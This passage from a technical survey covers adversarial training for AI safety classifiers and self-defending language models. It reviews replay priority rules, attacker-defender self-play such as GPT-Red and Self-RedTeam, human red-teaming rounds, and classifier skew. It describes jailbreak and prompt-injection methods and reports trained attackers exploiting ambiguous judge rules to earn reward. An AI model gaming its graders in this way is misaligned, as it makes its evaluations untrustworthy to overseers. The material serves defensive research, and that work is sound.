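where $q_g^{(t)}$ is the share of family $g$ in round $t$, $e_g^{(t)}$ is its miss rate and $\eta$ is a step size. If the three families start with equal shares and $\eta$ is 1, the shares after one round are 0.51, 0.28 and 0.21. If the miss rates stayed the same for five rounds, the shares would be 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

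This update has a direct link to the min-max problem behind adversarial training. For a fixed list of families, and with miss rates measured at the same false positive rate, developers want to solve

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, e_g(\theta)$$

No mixture of families has a higher miss rate than the worst family alone, so the inner maximum equals the highest miss rate of any family. Suppose developers update the mixture with multiplicative weights and a suitable step size, and each new classifier fits the current mixture as well as possible. Then, with $G$ families, the worst family's miss rate, averaged over $T$ rounds, exceeds the best achievable worst-case rate by at most $\sqrt{\ln G / (2T)}$.

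For three families, this margin is 21 percentage points after 12 rounds and 7 points after 100. The result applies to the average over all the saved classifiers, as if the operator picked one at random for each prompt, and only to families on the list. It explains why weighting by accumulated failures makes sense against an attacker who chooses the weakest family, but it offers little assurance to a developer who retrains a dozen times while new families keep appearing.

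Multiplicative weights also react slowly when the weak point moves. Suppose that after the five rounds above, A's miss rate falls to 5% while B's stays at 30%. A has built up so much more weight than B that B's weight needs another 12 rounds to match it. A larger step size helps only if the miss rates are accurate, since it also magnifies errors in measuring them.

Worst-group training minimizes the loss on whichever attack family is currently worst. In its simplest form, that family gets all the attack examples. Practical versions usually shift the weights gradually with a multiplicative update. However, the highest of many measured miss rates is often high by chance. If developers test 50 families with 20 prompts each and the true miss rate is 30% for all of them, the highest measured rate will be 50% or more over nine times in ten. A large classifier can also fit all its training examples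 almost perfectly, which makes every family look solved. Developers therefore need to measure miss rates on examples held out of training.

| Rule | A (0.90) | B (0.30) | C (0.02) | What developers who use it are betting on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Current miss rates say little about what to train on |
| Proportional to error | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.02 | The families with the most misses benefit most from training |
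| Square root of error | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 | The same, but the measured rates are noisy |
| Proportional, with 10% shared equally | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | A small fixed share is enough to maintain old skills |
| Rank | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | The order of the families is reliable, but the exact rates are not |
| Rank, with 10% for staleness | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 | Old measurements need refreshing |
| Learnability | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.06 | The classifier learns most from families it sometimes catches |
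| Multiplicative weights, after five rounds | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Attackers will settle on the family with the worst record |
| Worst family only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Attackers will find the weakest family, and the developers have identified it correctly |

### Replaying failures in Safety Self-Play

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, tested a priority rule on language models that learn to resist attacks themselves, without training a separate safety classifier. In their system, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both attacker and defender. It receives a harmful goal, writes a prompt meant to get past its own safeguards, and answers it. A separate judge model scores the answer from 1 (refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The defender's reward is 1 for the lowest score and 0 for the highest, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus the defender's.

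When either role earns a reward below 0.5, the system stores the failure. It keeps successful attack prompts for the defender to practise on and goals that the attacker failed to achieve for the attacker. It then chooses what to replay with an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for items that it has rarely replayed:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

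Here $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in that role's pool, and $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$. After each replay, the system replaces the old reward with the new one and deletes the item if the new reward is at least 0.5.

Overwriting old priorities corrects outdated ones, at least for the items that come up. Deleting solved attacks keeps effort on unsolved ones, but the defender can then no longer tell from the pool whether a deleted attack has started working again. Wang and colleagues found that newer failures replaced most of the early ones in the defender's pool as training went on.

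They compared the full system with one that replayed stored failures uniformly at random and one that replayed none. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over six attack methods. An attack prompt counted as successful if the judge scored the answer 3 or higher.

| Model | No replay | Uniform replay | Upper-confidence-bound replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
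| Llama3-8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral3-8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The rule roughly halved the attack success rate on Qwen2.5 and Llama3 compared with uniform replay. On Mistral3 the average barely changed. The rule did slightly worse than uniform replay on three of the six attacks against Mistral3 and one against Vicuna. The figure for another Vicuna attack is uncertain because the paper reports it as 10.1% in this comparison and 5.1% in its main results. Rates under both methods were far below those of the undefended models, which ranged from 32% to 96%, so most of the protection came from the rest of the training.

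The gains also probably did not come from favouring the worst failures. Each pool levelled off at about 80 items. At that size, the bonus is 2.96 for an item that the system has never replayed and 2.09 after one replay. If the judge gives whole-number scores, every prompt in the defender's pool has a score of 4 or 5, and the first term of the formula is either 0.75 or 1. Severity can therefore change a failure's priority by at most 0.25, compared with the drop of 0.87 after one replay. With these settings, the rule is closer to cycling through the pool than to concentrating on the most severe failures.

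Wang and colleagues also measured how often the trained models refused safe questions from the OR-Bench benchmark. Models trained with Safety Self-Play refused 24% to 25% of them, compared with 28% to 36% for four other defences. They don't report this rate for the version with uniform replay, so the effect of the priority rule on refusals of safe questions is unknown.

### Learning which failure modes to train on

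Fixed formulas rely on an assumed relationship between error and the value of training. Kazoom and colleagues tried to learn that relationship from results. Their classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-base, predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The task doesn't involve harmful content or an adaptive adversary.

In each round, a language model first writes new test sentences with intended labels. The sentences that the classifier gets wrong then go through the three-judge check. The model's example material was chosen in two ways. Each way produced about 30,000 candidates, of which roughly 6,000 to 6,600 remained for clustering.

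A small neural network gives each cluster a probability of being selected, based on statistics such as the cluster's size, how new it is, the classifier's average loss and uncertainty on it, and how well earlier training on similar clusters worked. The system then draws examples from the selected clusters up to a fixed budget. Kazoom and colleagues call their method a failure-mode contextual bandit, after the bandit problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs.

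After retraining the classifier, the system calculates a reward for the choice:

$$G = \Delta_{\text{robust}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term is the change in accuracy on difficult validation examples. The second is any drop in accuracy on ordinary validation examples, and the third is the share of the budget that the system used. $\beta_f$ and $\beta_c$ set the size of the penalties. The network then becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward.

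The full method raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on SNLI, 6 on Adversarial NLI and 17 on MultiNLI, three public benchmarks for this task. Much of the improvement would have occurred without the bandit because the classifier also received new training data, so the comparisons with the same budget are more informative.

| How the system chose clusters | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
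|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| At random | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Highest average loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| Learned bandit | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |

On all three benchmarks, choosing the clusters with the highest loss worked better than choosing at random, and the bandit worked better still. On MultiNLI, however, choosing at random provided two thirds of the total gain. The accuracies come without a range across repeated runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

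The full method reached 92.60% accuracy on SNLI. Without the original training data mixed in, accuracy was 90.54%, which supports the objection that a classifier also needs examples it already handles. Without the judges it was 91.68%, so wrong labels did some harm. When the network stopped learning after the first round, accuracy was 91.20%, which suggests that the most useful clusters changed as the classifier improved. Selecting individual failures instead of clusters gave 90.85%.

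Kazoom and colleagues suggest that rules based on loss or uncertainty do worse because they may oversample noisy or redundant failures. Their own reward is also coarse. The system retrains once per round and gives every selected cluster the same reward, so a useless cluster gets credit if the others helped. Estimating each cluster's value separately would require one retraining run per cluster. They tried this on SNLI as an upper limit, and accuracy reached 93.40%.

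A safety classifier would need a different forgetting penalty, one that separately tracks the miss rate on each earlier attack family and the false positive rate. Average accuracy on ordinary examples could stay the same while the classifier stopped detecting a whole family of earlier attacks, if that family made up a small part of the validation set.

### Samplers in simulated driving and delivery

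Two reinforcement learning studies changed only how the system chose its practice tasks. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) trained a driving policy in simulated traffic, where a generator makes other vehicles behave dangerously. The sampler weights each scenario by the predicted probability that the current policy will fail to complete it. A separate model predicts this probability because rerunning every scenario would take too long.

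They compared this sampler with three others, using the same generator for all four. The static sampler used fixed ratings of complexity and risk, and the history-based one used the policy's past performance in each scenario. The table gives crash rates and their standard deviations across training runs.

| Sampler | Normal traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 |
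| Static | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 35.50% ± 4.37 |
| History-based | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 34.97% ± 1.85 |
| Predicted failure | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 |

Prioritizing past failures was no better than random sampling. Prioritizing predicted failures gave the lowest crash rates, but in adversarial traffic its advantage over random sampling was 1.9 percentage points, less than the spread between runs. In normal traffic, it reached a crash rate below 16% after about 564,000 training steps, compared with 693,000 for random sampling. Mei and colleagues report a larger reduction of 40.6%, but they compared their full system with one that also used a different generator.

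They attribute the weak result for past failures to outdated records. Developers of safety classifiers can largely avoid this problem because scoring a stored prompt takes far less computation than simulating a drive. They can run the current classifier on the whole failure pool before each round, without needing a second model to predict the results.

If a crash is unavoidable, the policy gets a large penalty whatever it does and learns little about how to avoid crashes. Before sampling, Mei and colleagues therefore trained the generator to prefer scenarios that a rule-based expert driver could survive. This reduced the number of unsolvable scenarios in their test from 606 to 20. Under random sampling, the policy's crash rate in normal traffic was 14.79% with this generator and 15.95% with an earlier one that had no such constraint. For a safety classifier, the corresponding step is to remove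 examples that are mislabelled or lack necessary context before calculating priorities.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *DeliveryGym* (2026). They trained a vision-language model to work as a courier in simulated cities. After every 200 training attempts, they tested it on fixed exercises for three skills: obeying traffic lights, getting around obstacles and planning several orders at once. Each skill's new weight was 80% of its old weight plus 20% of its latest failure rate. They then divided 70% of the practice tasks among the skills in proportion to these weights, after adding 0.05 to each so that no skill disappeared from training. The other 30% came from the ordinary mix.

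After 100 updates, the courier earned an average of 18% more over three training runs than one trained on the ordinary mix alone, 14% more than one whose targeted practice ignored the test results, and 10% more than one whose shares stayed fixed at the initial failure rates. These results imply that targeting the initial weaknesses raised income by about 7% over the ordinary mix, and that updating the targets provided the rest of the gain.

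Smoothing makes the weights less sensitive to one bad test, but it also delays their response when the classifier improves. If Kang and colleagues' rule were applied to the three attack families and A's miss rate fell from 90% to 5%, B's weight would not exceed A's until the sixth update. The delay did little harm in their work because their courier faced a fixed set of skills and no opponent. An adaptive adversary could exploit B during those rounds, while most of the targeted training still went to A.

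## Training loops in which the attacker also learns

Developers use priority rules to choose among attacks they already have. As the classifier improves, it catches more of the stored attacks, leaving fewer failures to train on. Developers then need new attacks, preferably ones adapted to what the classifier has learned.

### Where new attacks come from

| Source of attacks | What happens when the classifier improves | Main weakness |
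|---|---|---|
| Fixed archive | The attacks stay the same, and fewer of them still work | The archive runs out of failures |
| Rounds of human attackers | People look for new gaps in the latest version | Each round costs time and money |
| Frozen attacking model | The model may adjust its attempts, but its skill stays the same | It may stop finding attacks that work |
| Attacker trained alongside the defence | Training reinforces whatever now gets through | It may settle on one trick or exploit the judge |

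A frozen attacker is a language model whose weights the developers don't update. If it can query the defence, it can still learn from its failures within a session. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI. With the same number of queries, a frozen model that saw the result of each attempt before making the next broke more test cases than one that made independent attempts. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, unless someone stores it.

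An attacker trained alongside the defence works like a priority rule, without anyone calculating shares. Its training rewards attacks that get past the current defence, so it produces more of them, which the defence then trains on. This is co-evolution, which *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a process in which new attacks change which defences work and new defences change which attacks succeed.

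### Two studies with human attackers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, first trained a classifier to recognize offensive messages using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers added nine harmless messages for every offensive one, retrained the classifier on all the data so far and began another round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

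The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Retraining also seems to have created few new weaknesses. In the second and third rounds, fewer than 1% of the submitted messages got past the latest classifier but not the original.

For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. A classifier trained on these ordinary messages had an F1 score of 41.8 out of 100 on test messages from the three adversarial rounds, compared with 67.6 for the one trained on adversarial messages. The gap is partly because the test messages came from the same rounds as the second classifier's training data. A fairer comparison uses the classifier trained only on the first adversarial round. On messages from the third round, which workers had written to beat a later version, it scored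 32.1, while the classifier trained on all the ordinary messages scored 13.7. Adversarial training therefore helped somewhat against later attacks, but 32.1 is still a low score.

The training also made the classifier block more harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia test, the share of offensive comments it caught rose from 82% to 86% over the three rounds, but the share of blocked comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%. The harmless messages in the new training data came from friendly small talk, so few of them probably resembled the attacks.

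The researchers then asked workers to write offensive replies within a conversation. The workers' average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier so far, because a reply that is harmless alone can be offensive in context. A new classifier that read the earlier turns had an F1 score of 66.4 on such replies, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the reply.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to build a classifier that almost never failed. The classifier read a passage of fiction with a proposed next sentence and had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury. The team collected missed examples in three ways: people wrote some unaided, a language model reworded those, and people wrote more with a tool that suggested edits. After each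 step, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

The training set stayed at 166,210 examples as adversarial examples replaced ordinary ones, eventually making up about 11% of the set. Contractors' average time to find a miss rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Misses found in the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that training had not fixed.

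The classifier performed no worse on ordinary text. Each version missed two or three of 2,447 injuries and blocked roughly a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can generate another sentence after a false alarm, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be unusable.

Doubling the search time is a small gain given the project's goal. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes the original aim as a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced an injurious sentence. Redwood Research later updated its announcement of the results to call the post's tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". The measured time also depends on the attacker. Contractors tended to find borderline cases in the stronger classifiers, while the researchers, who searched differently, found clear injuries. The team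 also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker.

### How training on the latest attack goes in circles

Both teams retrained on all the attacks they had collected. An example with two attack families shows the risk of using only the latest ones. Suppose that three classifiers have the same false positive rate and catch these shares of attacks:

| Classifier trained on | Catches from A | Catches from B |
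|---|---|---|
| Family A only | 95% | 50% |
| Family B only | 50% | 95% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

If the developers have just trained on A, the attacker switches to B and half of the attacks get through. The developers then train on B alone, the attacker returns to A, and half get through again. This can go on indefinitely. The developers may not notice, because every new classifier catches 95% of the attacks they have just collected.

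The classifier trained on both families lets through 20% of attacks whichever family the attacker uses. It does worse than a specialist when tested on the latest attack, but better against an attacker who can switch. The developers could also keep both specialists and choose one at random for each prompt. Either family would then succeed 27.5% of the time, the average of 5% and 50%. Or they could block any prompt that either specialist flags, which catches at least 95% of each family but can double the false positive rate.

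A priority rule that trains only on the weakest family causes this cycle. Multiplicative weights dampen it because a family's share of training depends on its whole record of misses.

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, applies the same idea to both sides. Each player responds to the opponent's entire history instead of the latest move. If $S(\theta, a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against classifier $\theta$, the next classifier and the next attack are

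$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} S(\theta, a_s), \qquad a_{t+1} = \arg\max_{a} \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} S(\theta_s, a)$$

The developers train on all past attacks, and the attacker looks for whatever works best on average against all past classifiers. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the two sides' average choices approach an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

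Her proof assumes that each side has a finite list of strategies, that one side's gain is the other's loss, and that each side finds its best response every time. Real attackers and developers search an enormous space of texts and models and find only approximate best responses. Like the guarantee for multiplicative weights, the result concerns averages over the whole history, not the latest classifier. Even when the assumptions hold, convergence can be very slow if there are many strategies.

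Developers can approximate this method by training against a population of opponents instead of only the latest one. The population can include saved older versions, separately trained models or both. As with other adversarial training, this protects only against the kinds of attack that those opponents produce.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red and its many defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacker trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on one of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red mainly produces prompt injections, instructions meant to make a model disobey its developer or user, often placed in a web page or file. The defenders are language models that resist attacks themselves, without a separate safety classifier.

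Each step of the self-play training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as searching the web, and one of the defenders.
2. It gives the attacker a harmful goal and one place where it may insert text, such as a single search result.
3. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, sees the results and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks give the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker could not control.
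5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 4 serves the same purpose as the checks on a failure pool, but it matters more when the attacker learns, because training also rewards the attacker for fooling the judge. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, where an automatic check counted a reasonable answer as a violation. For jailbreaks, they also rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and only asked the model to reformat it, since the answer gives the user no new information.

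In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed, settling on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker can keep earning rewards from one method as long as it works, so the rewards don't push it to find others. Once the defender has learned to resist that class of attacks, the attacker supplies little new training data.

Training against many defenders reduced this problem, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack. No single method worked on all of them, so the attacker had to find each defender's weakness. In one run, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tested each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

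The researchers compared frozen and trained attackers in smaller, controlled experiments on tasks in which a model must follow its developer's instructions despite conflicting messages. They trained defenders against three attackers: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. Robustness on held-out tests rose fastest and ended highest for defenders trained against the self-play attacker.

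They also ran saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later defenders to test whether it was improving or only cycling through the same strategies. Later versions did better against nearly all the defenders. An attacker trained against a fixed defender learned mainly to beat that defender and did worse against others.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted after training on weaker attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the model was also robust to attacks and tasks it hadn't trained on, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of attacks by their average success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set. Some tests contain wrong labels or ambiguous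 cases, so even a perfect model could score below 100%.

This is good evidence that training on weak attacks helps against stronger ones from the same source. It is weaker evidence that the training helps against new attack families, because GPT-Red produced both the weak and the strong attacks, and splitting them by strength doesn't ensure that any family is left out of training. Agentic coding was a new setting for the defence, but the attacks there could still use disguises seen in training.

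Two other tests used tasks from a public prompt injection competition held in 2025. The researchers corrected one grading error and found that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack people wrote for the competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same tasks and could query the model, its average success rate per attempt was below 4%. An unfamiliar adaptive attacker could do better, because the human-written attacks were a fixed set and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's methods.

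The gains also cannot all be credited to GPT-Red. OpenAI compares GPT-5.6 with its earlier models, which differ from it in other ways, and the models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, the attacks that most safety classifiers have to stop.

### AgentPolicyForge, a guard trained on a growing archive

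Few studies train a separate classifier in this way. DARWIN evolves its attacker along with its guard, and *DuoGuard* (2025) trains an attack generator and a safety classifier against each other. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a control that shows how much the changing attacks contribute.

Their guard is the language model Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned to check an AI agent's actions. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a bank transfer, and the guard decides whether the call breaks a written policy, such as a $500 limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 draws on an archive of strategies to write requests meant to lead the agent into a violation. Only this archive and the guard change during training.

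In each of ten rounds, the system generates requests, runs the proposed calls in a sandbox and labels them. It then trains the guard on equal numbers of violations and permitted calls. The violations include some the guard missed, some it caught and some saved from earlier rounds. Calls the guard wrongly blocked make up 15% to 20% of the permitted half when enough are available.

New strategies come from the results of past attacks, and each must pass a trial on training tasks before it enters the archive. Most must get past the guard at least once where the old archive failed, and must gain more successes than they lose. To allow exploration, others only have to match the old archive's total successes. The archive grew from 18 to 25 strategies.

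The control kept the archive at the original 18 strategies and otherwise followed the same procedure. The attack success rate here is the share of harmful episodes in which at least one forbidden call goes through before the guard blocks anything. The false positive rate is the share of harmless episodes with at least one blocked call. The guard gives each call a level from 0 to 4 and normally blocks only calls at level 4. Under the strict rule, it also blocks calls at levels 2 and 3, which it flags to be checked or changed.

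| Guard | Attack success | False positives | Attack success, strict rule | False positives, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Fixed archive | 10.84% | 6.73% | 2.80% | 12.52% |
| Growing archive | 8.22% | 7.48% | 2.99% | 12.52% |

Under the normal rule, training with the fixed archive provided about three quarters of the reduction in attack success, and the growing archive provided the rest. The guard trained on the growing archive missed 44 of 535 harmful episodes, compared with 58 for the guard trained on the fixed archive. It also blocked more harmless episodes, 40 of 535 compared with 36.

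Under the strict rule, the advantage disappeared, and the guard with the growing archive missed one more attack than the control. Shang and colleagues found the reason by comparing individual decisions. Of the 15 misses that the growing archive had corrected under the normal rule, the control had already flagged 13 at level 2. Training on new strategies had mostly made the guard more likely to block calls that it already rated as suspicious. Lowering the threshold can have a similar effect, so it is unclear whether the growing archive made the guard better at telling violations from permitted calls.

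Training itself helped slightly, as both trained guards had fewer misses and fewer false positives than the untrained one under the strict rule. The experiment had only one training run per condition, and all the guards faced the same prepared attacks. A test with attackers who adapt to each guard might show a larger benefit from the growing archive, or no benefit.

### Self-play compared with training the defender alone

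*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in June 2025 that also trains language models themselves to resist attacks. One model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look innocent, or a harmless one to look suspicious, and the defender answers it. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the game also penalizes over-blocking.

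The paper proves that at equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the two would not be at equilibrium. However, the proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means whatever the judge model classifies as safe. A defender that refuses everything is also safe in this sense, so the proof doesn't rule out over-blocking.

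The table compares self-play with training only the defender, using Qwen2.5-14B. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities. The first four rows give the share of attack prompts that succeeded, according to each benchmark's own scoring method.

| Test | Original model | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
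| WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on three of the four sets of attacks and about equally well on DAN. It also refused 3.1% of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 1.2%, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more readily.

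Another limitation of the comparison is that the defender-only version seems to have trained without disguised attacks, because all the training prompts began as plain requests and only the self-play attacker rewrote some of them. If so, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the attacker adapting and how much came from training on disguised requests at all. The control in AgentPolicyForge separates these effects better because both of its guards trained on disguised requests.

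Liu and colleagues also attacked the trained model with methods that adjust to its answers. One method, which plans conversations over several turns, succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 66% after self-play. The success rates of two others, which revise single prompts, fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. Self-play therefore helped against attackers outside the training loop, but it reduced the success rate of the strongest one by a much smaller proportion.

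When the researchers trained the attacker against a fixed defender, it collapsed as OpenAI's had. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. The collapsed attacker used similar attack patterns even when it started from very different requests. It also drifted from the original request's intent more often, so some of its apparent successes would make poor training examples.

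### Keeping the attacks diverse

If the attacker collapses to one kind of attack, the classifier can keep training on the same failure mode while others remain unfixed. Developers can prevent this by using many defenders, as OpenAI did, or by no longer rewarding the attacker for attacks it has already found.

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Active Attacks*. They trained an attacker to search for prompts that draw harmful answers from a small language model, and periodically fine-tuned that model to refuse the prompts found so far, so the attacker was no longer rewarded for them. They also reset the attacker to its original weights after each interval, because an attacker that has specialized in one kind of prompt is slow to try others. The attacker found easy attacks in the first rounds and harder ones later, which formed a curriculum without manual design.

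After the last round, Yun and colleagues produce the final model by fine-tuning the defender on the pooled attacks from all rounds. This avoids favouring the latest attacks, which is also why fictitious play trains on the full history.

They compared this method with an otherwise similar attacker whose target never changed. The new attacker's prompts drew harmful answers 31.28% of the time from a model trained on the fixed-target attacks. The fixed-target attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the new attacks. The new method therefore covered nearly everything the fixed-target attacker had found and much that it had missed. The periodic fine-tuning added only about 6% to the training time.

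Diversity levelled off after five rounds, which may mean that the attacker had covered the main kinds of harmful request or that it had reached the limit of what it could find. Researchers often measure diversity by comparing numerical representations of the prompts, but Yun and colleagues found that prompts could score as diverse while nearly all concerned the same kind of harm, so they also measured how widely the prompts were spread across harm categories. Developers of a safety classifier would also need to count disguises, since prompts about ten kinds of harm can all use the same one.

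A third way to keep attacks diverse is to store them in an archive. Quality-diversity search, one of the methods Dong and colleagues review, divides attacks into many groups by behaviour and keeps the strongest in each. A new attack competes only within its group, so one very successful family cannot push out the others. However, the method preserves only the differences that its groups describe, and someone has to choose those groups.

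The attacks from *Active Attacks* also worked as training data for other models. Nine models with 3 to 70 billion parameters resisted 97% to 99% of test attacks after fine-tuning on prompts found against a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test attacks came from the six attack-generation methods that the study compared, including *Active Attacks* itself. Every added training example ended in a refusal. Scores on six benchmarks of general ability hardly changed, but those benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that look like attacks.

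## Why hard examples alone make a classifier worse

Priority rules and adaptive attackers both fill the training data with examples that the current classifier gets wrong. A classifier trained only on those examples tends to block more harmless prompts than one trained on a broader mix, and it can also miss more attacks.

### Hard and easy examples

An example is hard if the current classifier gets it wrong or gets it right with little confidence, and easy if the classifier gets it right with high confidence. Missed attacks and false alarms are hard, and so is a harmless question that the classifier only just allows. An example that is hard in one round of training can be easy in the next.

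*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* turns this into an exact rule. Sangfor's update system, which the paper calls SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails), runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each new example, with some randomness in the output. The guardrail's first output token is its verdict, and the probability of that token is its confidence. If $e$ is the number of wrong verdicts and $\bar p$ is the average confidence, the example is hard when

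$$e \ge 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \bar p \le 0.8$$

A phishing request that the guardrail flags in all eight runs counts as hard if the guardrail's average confidence is 0.75 and easy if it is 0.95.

A batch of hard examples can skew a classifier in two ways. It can change the share of harmful examples in the training data (base-rate skew), or it can link an unusual form to harm because no benign example has that form (surface-form skew).

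### Base-rate skew

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples gives a harmless question about locks a score of 0.30. The odds of harm are then 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The developers now train on failures with three harmful examples for every benign one. If nothing else about the examples changes, a well-fitted classifier multiplies the odds for every input by three:

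$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = 3 \cdot \frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 1.29, \qquad s' \approx 0.56$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now blocks the question, although it has learned nothing new about locks.

The skew can also go the other way. If most of the failures are false alarms, the benign share rises and the classifier lets more through. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes the Qwen team's guard models, found that doubling the proportion of safe examples from an even mix made the guard more permissive, and its labels for some borderline test examples changed from unsafe to safe. The team used this effect to label examples "controversial" when models trained on different mixes disagreed about them.

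Developers can undo this skew exactly by dividing the odds by three, which returns the score for the question about locks to 0.30. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 has the same effect on verdicts, because a score of 0.75 means odds of three. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey of methods for rebalancing training data, describes the same pattern in logistic regression models. Rebalancing inflated the predicted probabilities for the rarer class and didn't improve how the models ranked cases. It improved the balance between the two kinds of error only as much as moving the threshold did.

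Resetting the threshold after every round to keep the false positive rate fixed removes base-rate skew. Guardrails that give their verdict as a word are more exposed to this skew. If the system picks the more probable of two verdicts, its threshold is fixed at 0.5, so any change in the training mix changes what it blocks.

### Surface-form skew

The correction works only if the selected examples are typical of their class. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) shows this for classifiers built from decision trees. Dividing out the change in class shares is exact when resampling leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. It failed to improve calibration after resampling that generated new examples of the rarer class, because those examples changed the distribution within that class. Selecting failures also changes the distribution within a class, since failures are concentrated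 in the forms that the classifier handles badly.

If 300 of the missed attacks are scenes from plays and the training data contains no harmless plays, the classifier can fit the data by treating every play as harmful. It may then give a harmless comic scene a score of 0.99. Dividing the odds by three lowers the score only to 0.97. A threshold above 0.97 would let the scene through, but also a plainly worded phishing request with a score of 0.90. Recalibration applies one rule to all scores and keeps them in the same order, so it can't move the scene below the phishing request. To change that order, developers have to add harmless plays to the training data.

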